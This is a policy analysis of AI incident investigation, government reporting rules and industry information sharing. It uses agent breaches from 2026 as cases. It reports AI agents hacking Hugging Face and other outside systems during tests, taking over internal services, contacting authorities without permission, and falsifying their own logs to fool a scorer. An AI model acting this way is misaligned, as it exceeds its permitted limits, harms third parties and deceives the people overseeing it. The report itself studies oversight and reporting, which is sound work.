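| Access to evidence | Everything the company has kept | What the company agrees to share | What the law lets it demand |
| Who controls publication | The company | The investigator, subject to the company's redactions | The investigator, subject to legal limits |
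| Usual time | Days to weeks | Weeks | A year or more for a major accident |
| Main weakness | The company judges itself | The company can decline to invite anyone next time | Slow, and expensive to staff |

Invited investigators bring skills that the company may lack. Johnson notes that critics want developers to use established security firms instead of small non-profits such as METR and Redwood. A serious incident needs both, because a security firm can establish which systems an intruder entered and what it took, while METR tried to explain why hundreds of agents joined in.

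Statutory investigation is most developed in aviation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can compel evidence from the airline and the manufacturer, chooses which questions to investigate, and publishes its conclusions. Both companies supply experts because they know the aircraft best, but they do not write the findings. The board's purpose is to prevent future accidents, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages so that people have less reason to hide their mistakes. The board is separate from the aviation regulator, whose own decisions may have contributed to a crash.

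An investigator like this could have asked why OpenAI's staff did not stop the test on 27 June. It would not have needed an invitation from OpenAI, so it would have had less reason to soften its report. But the protection for witnesses has limits. The NTSB must notify law enforcement if it uncovers a possible crime or cyberattack, according to Control Global's *Government and industry organizations' gaps in understanding control system cybersecurity*. Many agent incidents look like cyberattacks from the start, so copying that rule might bring the police into nearly every case and make engineers less willing to talk.

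Other differences weaken the comparison. A plane crash is hard to miss, while Anthropic did not notice the false police tip for about two months. A flight recorder is built to survive the accident, but an AI agent might edit the logs of what it did. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so findings that take 18 months are still useful, whereas an AI developer would have replaced its model several times by then. Engineers can usually reproduce a broken part's failure by testing a similar part, but nobody can yet reliably trace what an agent did back to a particular step in its training.

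The number of incidents is also a problem. Airliners seldom crash, so the NTSB can study each crash thoroughly, but no agency could do the same for hundreds of agent incidents a year. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a way to choose which incidents to study closely. Companies would log every case in which an agent clearly violates the intentions of developers or users, and the most serious cases would get a deeper investigation. Someone other than the company should choose those cases, or at least check a random sample of the ones the company judged minor. OpenAI's on-call staff, for example, would probably have judged the events of 27 June minor.

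### Independent investigation and the evidence it needs

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, proposes compulsory independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses. GovAI says the voluntary inquiries found concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. Including near-misses matters because people can learn from them with less harm done. An outside investigation of OpenAI's trouble in early July, before the tests resumed, could have prevented Hugging Face from being affected at all.

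The brief also calls for more reliable agent attribution, meaning ways to establish which agent took an action and who was running it. Hugging Face announced its break-in four days before OpenAI told it whose agents were responsible. Epoch AI likewise could not verify which models had tried to exploit its website. Agents could carry an identifier that the websites they visit can record. This would help more with careless developers than with criminals, who would remove the identifier. An agent willing to falsify its own records might remove it too. Developers would therefore also need to keep their own record of every outside system their agents contact, so that they could answer a victim's question within hours.

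GovAI wants rules on what data developers must preserve. METR's difficulties suggest what the list should contain:

- complete transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy that agents cannot alter;
- the exact time of each action, which was missing from the transcripts, so that the investigators had to reconstruct it;
- messages between agents, wherever they left them;
- the model itself, in secure storage, with a way for investigators to run it safely;
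- the alerts that staff received, what they decided and who made the decision.

Privacy is a weaker objection to keeping these records than to keeping users' conversations, because most of the records come from tests and contain little about real people. Cost is a stronger objection, since tests can launch tens of thousands of agents at once. A developer could keep everything for a few months and then keep only what relates to an alert, but the initial period must be long enough for someone to notice an incident. OpenAI found the Medicare breach about two months after it happened, by which time a company that deleted its test records after 30 days would have lost the evidence.

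The brief also proposes requiring developers to plan how to fix failures and having someone check that they make the changes. OpenAI ran its tests again within two days of the early July repairs, and no outsider had to agree that the repairs were sufficient. A rule for serious cases could require the investigator to see the results of an attempt to repeat the incident before the developer restarts the work.

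## Reporting incidents to governments

Outsiders cannot investigate an incident that a company keeps to itself, and in 2026 developers mostly decided for themselves what to disclose. GovAI notes that the public learned of the year's agent breaches from AI companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Most of the breaches fell, or arguably fell, outside the definitions in those laws.

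| Regime | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the models that take the most computing power to train | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation, only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
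| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of the most advanced models | State authorities | 72 hours, from the start of 2027 | In New York, $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| White House demand of October 2026 | AI developers | Federal officials | Immediately | None named |

### The European Union's duty

Article 55 of the AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, in the wording quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out the Act's definition of a serious incident, which is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of the following:

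- a death, or "serious harm to a person's health";
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws "intended to protect fundamental rights";
- "serious harm to property or the environment".

DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has complained about the confusion. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents, but developers of general-purpose models can't rely on it because it covers only Article 73, a separate duty for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants.

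The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, supplies the missing deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories send a first report within two to 15 days depending on severity, an update every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The first report is due within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Reports must describe the chain of events, the model's role, the harm, the root cause and the corrective actions. Signatories must also look for incidents in the news, research papers and incident databases, and give outsiders a clear way to report them.

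Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), an incident is "resolved" once the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The developer therefore has considerable influence over when the 60-day period before the final deadline begins.

### The American states

The text of State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

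- **Tampering with weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- **Catastrophic harm.** This means "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- **Deception.** A model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

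A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical or similar weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

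The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. For example, it would not have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, because a user planning a shooting doesn't fit any of the four kinds of incident.

New York and Illinois will give developers much less time than California does to report incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the two states' laws use essentially the same definition as California's. Companies will therefore have to report an equally small set of events. Other states may follow, including Michigan and Massachusetts, where *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS lists bills on the most advanced models.

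### The White House demand

The federal government had no general reporting rule when the agent breaches came to light. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it. Older laws cover some of the consequences. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leak. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, so the investor rule may soon apply to it. But an incident can seriously harm others without much affecting the developer's share price.

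The White House changed its position within a day of learning about the visa applications that an Anthropic model had filed. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose and remedy incidents involving their models. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement. A few days later, according to Hoefer, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. The day after that, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their guidance on incident response, which also provides channels for reports but is voluntary. Given both the task force's statement and this guidance, developers could reasonably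 be unsure whether reporting is mandatory.

### China's rules

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that in July 2025 only China and the EU had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 2023, require a provider to tell the authorities when it finds illegal content in its service's output or users breaking the law with the service. The duty applies even if nobody has been harmed, so in this respect it is wider than the Western ones. But it is mainly for policing content and misuse, and it applies only to services offered to the public in China, so it probably wouldn't cover an agent that escaped an internal test.

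### Four cases under each definition

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same four cases. The first two, the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications, are real, and the other two are hypothetical. In the third, a user dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot that gave harmful answers. In the fourth, an agent in an internal test obtains a password to another company's server, and staff stop the agent before it uses the password. The results are interpretations of the definitions, and a court or regulator could disagree with them.

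| Case | EU AI Act | California, and New York and Illinois from 2027 | White House demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | **Unclear.** It may not have caused any of the listed harms, and it began in a test | **Not reportable**, according to California officials, though the deception clause is arguable | **Reportable** if it happened now, because agents hacked an outside company |
| Visa applications | **Not reportable.** The State Department processed none of them, and no listed harm followed | **Not reportable.** Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign that the model deceived its developer | **Reportable.** This case prompted the demand |
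| Suicide after long chatbot use | **Reportable** if the chatbot contributed, even indirectly, which the company may dispute | **Not reportable.** One death is far below the catastrophic threshold, and a harmful answer is not normally a loss of control | **Unclear.** The task force was concerned with security incidents |
| Near-miss in an internal test | **Not reportable.** No harm followed | **Not reportable**, unless the agent deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk | **Unclear.** The task force mentioned breaches and hacks, and this was not quite either |

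The European and American laws differ most over the suicide. In the EU, one death is enough to require a report, and the word "indirectly" means that the chatbot need not be the main cause. The developer still makes the initial judgement about whether its model contributed, and OpenAI denies responsibility in the Raine case. The American state laws cover disasters, so a hundred separate suicides would not count unless they formed a single incident. From July 2027, another Californian law, SB 243, will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, which will measure distress among users more than harm done by chatbots.

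### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

Jonathan Snow, of California's Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators on 10 August 2026 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later said that the law is not meant to require a report on every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

This is clearly right for three of the four kinds of incident. The breach did not injure anyone, and nobody has suggested that it did $1 billion of damage. The deception clause is harder to dismiss, because it requires no actual harm. Some of the agents falsified parts of their own records, and OpenAI could not easily claim that it had designed the test to elicit deception, because it was testing their ability to hack.

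There are good arguments on the other side. The falsifications that METR's investigators found were meant to fool an automatic scorer, which may not count as part of the developer's "controls or monitoring". Whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe is also debatable. But Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports, so the legislators heard the state's conclusion before the public knew about the altered records. California's attorney general has begun investigating the breach and could examine the question again.

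In August, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, after eight members of Congress objected that the dangers it addressed were hypothetical. Newsom's office replies that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

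### The dispute over Hugging Face in the EU

OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach, but it may not have been required to. Fischer and Presta explain that the breach arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, and the Code sets a deadline for reporting them, but neither document can broaden the Act's definition. If agents had opened Europeans' personal data, the Commission could have argued that this infringed a fundamental right. Most of the reported agent attacks did not expose such data.

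There is also disagreement about whether the Act applied. It exempts research, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers think the exemption covers testing. The Commission may disagree. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay inside the laboratory, since a developer should be free to find out what a model can do before selling it, but it is much harder to justify when an experiment leads to a break-in on another company's servers.

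Several news reports have described the Commission as already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Strictly speaking, it had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December 2026. The steps so far are:

1. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their incidents.
2. On 2 August the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models.
3. The office judged the documents insufficient and, by mid-October, had sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that its requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.
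4. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January.
5. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, as Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, recounts.

The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, so at least one European victim seems likely.

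The Act allows the Commission to fine a company for incorrect or misleading answers to its requests, even if the Commission never shows that the Hugging Face breach was reportable. A fine of 3% of turnover would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, whereas California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be a trivial expense.

### Harm thresholds, near-misses and internal tests

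Legislators have good reason to limit reporting to serious harm. A company can usually tell whether someone has died, but "near-miss" could describe almost anything that goes wrong in a test. If the law covered near-misses, a developer that launches thousands of agents to see how they misbehave might have to file thousands of reports, and a small government office could overlook the important ones. Companies might also test less thoroughly to avoid the paperwork.

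The drawback is that officials learn little until people have been hurt. The Code of Practice defines a near-miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise", but a near-miss alone does not trigger a report. GovAI would make near-misses reportable. The main reason, given by Hoefer, is that near-misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident reveals a single failure.

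This advantage is considerable when harmful incidents are rare. Suppose developers have 400 near-misses and four harmful incidents in a year, and 30% of each come from the same faulty type of monitor. If developers report only the harmful incidents, there is about a 65% chance (0.7⁴ + 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³) that officials see the fault no more than once. If they see it once, they will probably treat it as one company's mistake. If developers also report near-misses, officials will see the fault about 120 times.

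The agent breaches are also a strong reason to cover internal use, because they began in tests. SB 53 partly covers it. Its incident form includes a question about whether the model was in internal use, and large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. A developer might mention a worrying near-miss in these summaries, but they are about risk in general, and the developer chooses what to include.

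The Hugging Face timeline shows why a reporting law's scope and deadline both matter. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over one of its internal services, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. A law that covered internal control incidents and allowed 72 hours would have required a report by 8 July. With a 15-day deadline like California's, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. Officials might not have achieved anything useful in the three days before the break-in, but they could at least have asked why OpenAI had resumed its tests.

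A workable rule could set reporting deadlines according to how far an event progressed. Developers would promptly report any uninstructed action that reached a system outside the test environment, whether or not it did harm, and any agent that took control of important internal systems or deceived the people monitoring it. They could list lesser near-misses in a monthly summary for officials to sample, so that most failed experiments would not require urgent reports.

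### Confidential and public reports

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The state may share them with the governor, legislators, other state agencies or the federal government, but it must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce an annual report with anonymised totals.

Confidentiality matters because a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone else repeat it, and because a company will write more frankly if its competitors and the press won't see the report. But the public then can't check whether officials acted on the information. Anonymity may not work when there are so few cases. If the annual report lists one breach of another company's servers, many readers will guess whose agents were responsible.

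The government could avoid much of this conflict by publishing different details at different times. It could promptly announce that an incident had occurred, who was at risk and what they should do, then release the technical account once the developer had fixed the fault. Aggregate figures on how quickly companies detect and report incidents would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

California may eventually receive fewer incident reports directly. SB 53 lets the state designate a federal rule, or even a guidance document, as a substitute for its own reporting requirements if the federal standards are at least as strict. A developer could then comply by following the federal standards, which might not require a report to California. Companies would avoid writing several reports on one incident, but the state would need another way to get the information.

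### Liability for what a company reports

A frank report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards were inadequate. Hoefer observes that this information helps anyone trying to prevent the next incident, and also anyone suing or prosecuting the company. The company's lawyers will therefore advise it to write as little as the law permits.

A safe harbour for companies is a promise not to use a good-faith report against the company that made it. The narrowest version is a statement that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which the Commission makes about reports under Article 55. A stronger version would stop anyone from using the report itself in court, while letting victims prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. The widest version would protect the company from any penalty or lawsuit over the incident.

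The Super Intelligence Force's October demand named no penalty for companies that do not report, and accounts of it mention no protection for those that do. A White House memo of 7 December goes further on protection. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, reports that it directs federal agencies to spend a year encouraging companies to report cyber threats voluntarily, including incidents that no law requires them to disclose. Agencies are to propose ways to reduce the liability that can follow from reporting. A company that reports an incident could gain protection from legal exposure arising from it, but would still have to fix the weakness it reported.

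The memo leaves some difficult problems to the agencies. They can change how they enforce their own rules, but they generally can't stop a victim or a state from suing. A 2015 law protected companies that shared threat data with the government, but Congress let that protection lapse in January. The memo is also about cyber threats, so it may not cover a control incident like the visa applications, which involved no hacking. And it encourages voluntary reports, whereas the task force has called reports on AI incidents mandatory, so agencies will have to decide whether a company that complies can still claim the memo's protection.

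The argument for full liability is that a company has a reason to prevent damage if it may have to pay for it. Under a very wide safe harbour, a careless developer could escape liability by reporting the incident, and its victims, who already have little hope of compensation, would have none. American aviation uses a compromise. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

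GovAI recommends trying safe harbours on a small scale, which is sensible because nobody knows how much more candid they would make AI companies. The best version to try would protect the report itself but still allow the underlying facts to be used in court. A company should qualify only if it reports on time, warns the people affected and includes everything important it knows.

### Signs that reporting is failing

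If California's first annual report lists no incidents, that could mean that none occurred, that the definition is too narrow, or that companies are ignoring the law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the law includes no systematic way to check compliance, so the state has to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

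Comparing an empty register with other records can narrow down why it is empty. Officials could record which part of the definition each publicly known incident failed to meet. If most failed for the same reason, legislators would know what to change. The attorney general must also produce anonymised annual figures on warnings from developers' safety staff, whom SB 53 protects from retaliation. Many warnings alongside an empty register would suggest that companies were withholding reports. Members of the public can submit incidents through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the office is only obliged to review those from developers, so a victim's report could go unread.

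Late reports are easier to measure, as long as officials record when the event happened, when the developer noticed it and when the report arrived. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach about four weeks after discovering it, nearly twice California's 15-day limit. Anthropic took up to two weeks to report the false police tip, which would meet that limit but probably not a 72-hour one. A company can also gain time by arguing that it had not "discovered" an incident until its lawyers decided the event met the definition. It would be better to start the clock when staff first have good reason to suspect an incident. SB 53 already lets developers amend their reports, so they need not wait until they are sure of every detail.

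A report that arrives on time can still be nearly useless. California's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether the model was in internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. For that statement, a cautious lawyer might write that "an evaluation produced unexpected network activity, which the company has since remediated". The Code of Practice calls for much more, but the AI Office's dissatisfaction with the documents it received suggests that length isn't enough. A useful report names the model version and the affected systems, gives times for the main events, separates what the company knows from what it suspects, and describes the failed safeguard in enough detail that an engineer at another developer could check for the same fault.

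## Sharing research and warnings

A report to a government helps other developers only if someone shares its findings with them. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and a criminal banned from one chatbot can open an account with another. A warning about either has to arrive within hours or days and reach someone who can act on it. Research can take months, because its purpose is to improve methods rather than stop an attack.

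### What developers tell one another

The main private channel is an agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff and the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year deciding what to include. They settled on three subjects:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or doctored training data;
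- attempts to break into models or manipulate them, and who is behind the attempts;
- abilities that could do damage on a large scale, such as helping with biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum is voluntary and limited to its members, which in May 2026 were Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Forum's issue brief of that month lists nine permitted uses for the information, all connected with safety or security. For example, a company may train its model to resist a jailbreak that a rival reported, but may not use the rival's weakness in a sales pitch.

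The Frontier Model Forum first tried the idea with public material, alerting researchers at member companies to jailbreaks Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's reports on misuse. Persuading a company to reveal an unpublished flaw in its own product is harder. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged security weaknesses and collections of jailbreaks, and that this helped them make their models safer, but it gives no number of warnings or fixes. A comment on a discussion site, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a member that withholds information faces any consequence.

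The agreement probably excludes many harms to ordinary users. If a company found that very long conversations made some users' delusions worse, its rivals would benefit from knowing, but the finding has little to do with weapons or hacking. The agreement does cover autonomy, so OpenAI could have used it to warn other companies in late May 2026, when its staff saw an agent using an unapproved message board. Anthropic's models contacted real authorities without permission between May and August, and a warning from OpenAI might have prompted Anthropic to search its own logs sooner.

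### Public reports and government channels

Developers also publish reports on the misuse they have stopped. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists eight from OpenAI between February 2024 and October 2025, including reports on state-backed hackers and a covert Iranian influence operation. Anyone can read these reports, including companies outside the Forum and the criminals they describe. They appear months apart, so they are more useful for learning how attackers behave than for stopping a current attack. Each company also chooses which cases to describe, so the number of cases does not show how much misuse occurs.

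In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* for handling urgent matters. It has checklists of what a company should tell the agency when someone attacks an AI system or finds a weakness in one, and explains how the agency passes the information on. Following it is voluntary. The agency developed it using two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which government and industry specialists talked through an invented emergency. Such exercises are an inexpensive way to find out whether people know whom to contact. They can expose mistakes like OpenAI's sending its email about the Medicare breach to a public inbox.

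A playbook is useful only if the agency has people to carry it out. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that exchange threat data, notes that CISA has been issuing fewer alerts and blames cuts to federal staff and funding. In *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, Geller (2026) found that the agency had no visible part in the government's newest AI security project. CISA did help write the October guidance on agent incidents, so it still has some influence.

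Many industries have their own arrangements. Since the late 1990s, American banks, hospitals, power companies and others have set up information sharing and analysis centres. A member tells its centre about an attack, the staff check the details and remove the victim's name, and the other members receive a warning. A White House plan of July 2025 called for a centre of this kind for AI, and several related projects followed in the summer of 2026:

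- Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a federal group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information on security weaknesses.
- Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposes a "fusion center" for AI threats. The term usually means an office where several agencies pool their intelligence.
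- Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reports on plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, from an alliance linked to the chip company.

A small hospital cannot watch every warning channel, though more channels could reach more people. One alert from the health sector's existing centre, whose staff know which systems hospitals use, would serve the hospital better. The new AI bodies would then send their warnings to the existing centres instead of competing with them for members.

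### One warning from discovery to the public

Security teams commonly mark warnings with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that specify how far recipients may share them. Red is for the named individuals only. Amber+strict is for the recipient's organisation, and amber also includes its clients who need to know. Green is for the wider security community but not for publication, and clear is for anyone.

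In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, and later attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. Over about ten days, it investigated, banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. On 13 November, it published a report. The labels and deletions in the table are examples of how a company could handle such a case.

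| Recipient | What the recipient needs | What to remove | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's investigators | Full conversations and account records | Nothing | Red |
| An organisation under attack | Times, affected systems, a person to call | Other victims' names; other users' conversations | Amber+strict, or amber if its clients are also at risk |
| Police and intelligence agencies | Evidence of who the attackers are | Records of unrelated customers | Red |
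| Other developers | The pattern of requests; signs that identify the accounts | Victims' names; details of the developer's own model | Amber+strict |
| Sector centres | Signs of the attack that defenders can search for | The wording that got the model to help | Green |
| The public | What happened, who was at risk and what to do | Anything that would help someone repeat the attack | Clear |

Removing details from a report makes it less useful to other organisations. Some security specialists criticised Anthropic's public report for leaving out technical signs, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other organisations could have looked for in their logs. A company that does not want to publish these signs can send them to sector centres under a green label. Restricting a warning too tightly can also make it useless. For example, a hospital's security chief who receives a red warning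 cannot show it to the engineer who runs the affected server.

The labels have no legal force of their own. They work because a recipient who ignores them may get no more warnings, so they suit a group whose members deal with one another often. A developer that has never met a victim's staff should explain the label and ask them to confirm they understand it.

### Testing one another's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results on 27 August. Both companies used the ordinary API, with some safeguards outside the models relaxed so that the tests would measure the models themselves. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

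Each company found weaknesses in the other's models, and some in its own. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help simulated users with harmful projects, but judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far fewer but gave more wrong answers. Which company's models did better on these tests depends on how heavily wrong answers are weighted relative to unanswered questions.

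Testing by a rival is useful mainly because its tests are built on different assumptions from the developer's own. But each company chose which tests to run, and a test designed for one family of models may be unfair to another. The results also came late, after OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August. In late July Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking terms that forbid using the model to develop competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing, but companies that want to make such exchanges routine would need a standing exception to those terms.

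Governments have also run joint tests since 2024, through a network of safety institutes from nine countries and the European Union. In one exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and automatic graders made enough mistakes that people had to check their results. A developer that tests mainly in English would miss the weaker safeguards, and one that translates its tests could still miss them if it relies on automatic grading.

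The institutes publish the methods they use in these exercises, whereas their testing before release is usually confidential. Anyone can use the published methods, and an institute with few staff can learn from a larger one. The network's first trial showed that small differences in how institutes ran the same test could change the scores. Until the institutes agree on how to run a test, a difference between two countries' results may come more from how each ran it than from the model.

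### Funding and summarising research

Developers would never do some useful research, because it takes too long or might embarrass them. The UK's AI Security Institute started a fund for alignment research in 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The Frontier Model Forum's director has overseen more than $10 million for safety research and evaluations, according to NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*. A public fund can support work that no company wants, but its researchers may still need a company's permission to study the newest models.

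The anonymous comment on the Forum suggests that research could also be shared privately. A company's lawyers and press office might let it share safety findings with rival developers even when they would not let it publish them. That would be better than secrecy, but universities, smaller developers and governments would still not learn of the findings, and nobody outside the companies involved could check them.

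The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, summarizes the evidence for governments that cannot follow thousands of papers. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries nominated advisers. The report leaves the choice of policy to governments, which makes it easier for countries that disagree about regulation to accept the same summary. A yearly report is slow for this subject, so Bengio and colleagues also issued two shorter updates in late 2025. Even these updates cannot replace warnings, because an attack is likely to be over by the time dozens of experts have agreed on the wording.

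### From a workshop to federal guidance

Research can take a long time to change what organisations do. The American guidance on incident response is a good example because each step is dated.

1. In April 2025, NIST (2025) finalised the third revision of SP 800-61, its general guidance on responding to cybersecurity incidents. The second dated from 2012.
2. In July 2025, the White House's AI plan asked for AI to become part of incident response.
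3. On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants.
4. On 2 November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report, IR 8621.
5. NIST now plans to update SP 800-61 and is considering new resources to help developers prepare. It has announced no date for either.

The slides in NIST's *AI Incident Management* divide the work into updating existing practice for attacks on AI systems and giving new advice on misuse and malfunctions, particularly those that threaten national security or public safety.

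Speakers at the workshop disagreed about how much had to change. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argued that the usual cycle of preparing, detecting, containing and recovering still works if teams list their models and logs in advance and include machine learning engineers in exercises. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity agreed that the cycle applies but identified a weak point in each phase. For example, investigators cannot reconstruct what an agent did unless, before the incident, someone recorded the conditions needed to reproduce it. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University found that existing records rely on second-hand accounts and leave out important facts about the systems. She recommended a federal database with compulsory disclosure.

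NIST's plans reflect some of this advice. Its list of further work includes monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing information, and deciding what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. The list does not include compulsory disclosure, which NIST could not impose because its guidance is voluntary.

More than 15 months passed between the White House's request and IR 8621. During that time the agent breaches occurred, and NIST, the NSA and CISA wrote separate guidance on them in October. Hugging Face and CrowdStrike both had speakers at the workshop, and within three months both were dealing with a real case. Fast guidance can address such a case, but consultation is more likely to identify problems that the latest incident did not involve. It would help if NIST published drafts of parts of the revision as they became ready, so that companies don't have to wait for the whole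 document.

### What stops companies from sharing

| Obstacle | Proposed remedy | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Limit talks to technical safety matters, with lawyers present; exempt cyber threat data | No exemption for a joint decision to delay a model |
| Trade secrets | Remove details of the model's design; restrict what recipients may do with the rest | A breach of the restrictions is hard to detect |
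| Privacy | Delete personal details that recipients do not need | An attacker's email address is both personal and useful |
| Details useful to attackers | Label the warning; publish only after a fix | Nobody can fix every copy of an open-weight model |
| Fear of liability | Protect shared information from lawsuits and penalties | Existing US protection is temporary and covers only cyber threats |

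Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing on prices or holding back products, and sharing warnings about a jailbreak involves neither. In 2014 the US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns, because the information is technical and seldom touches on prices or business plans. The Forum has designed its system to stay within the law, and members can fix a flaw without discussing customers or launch dates.

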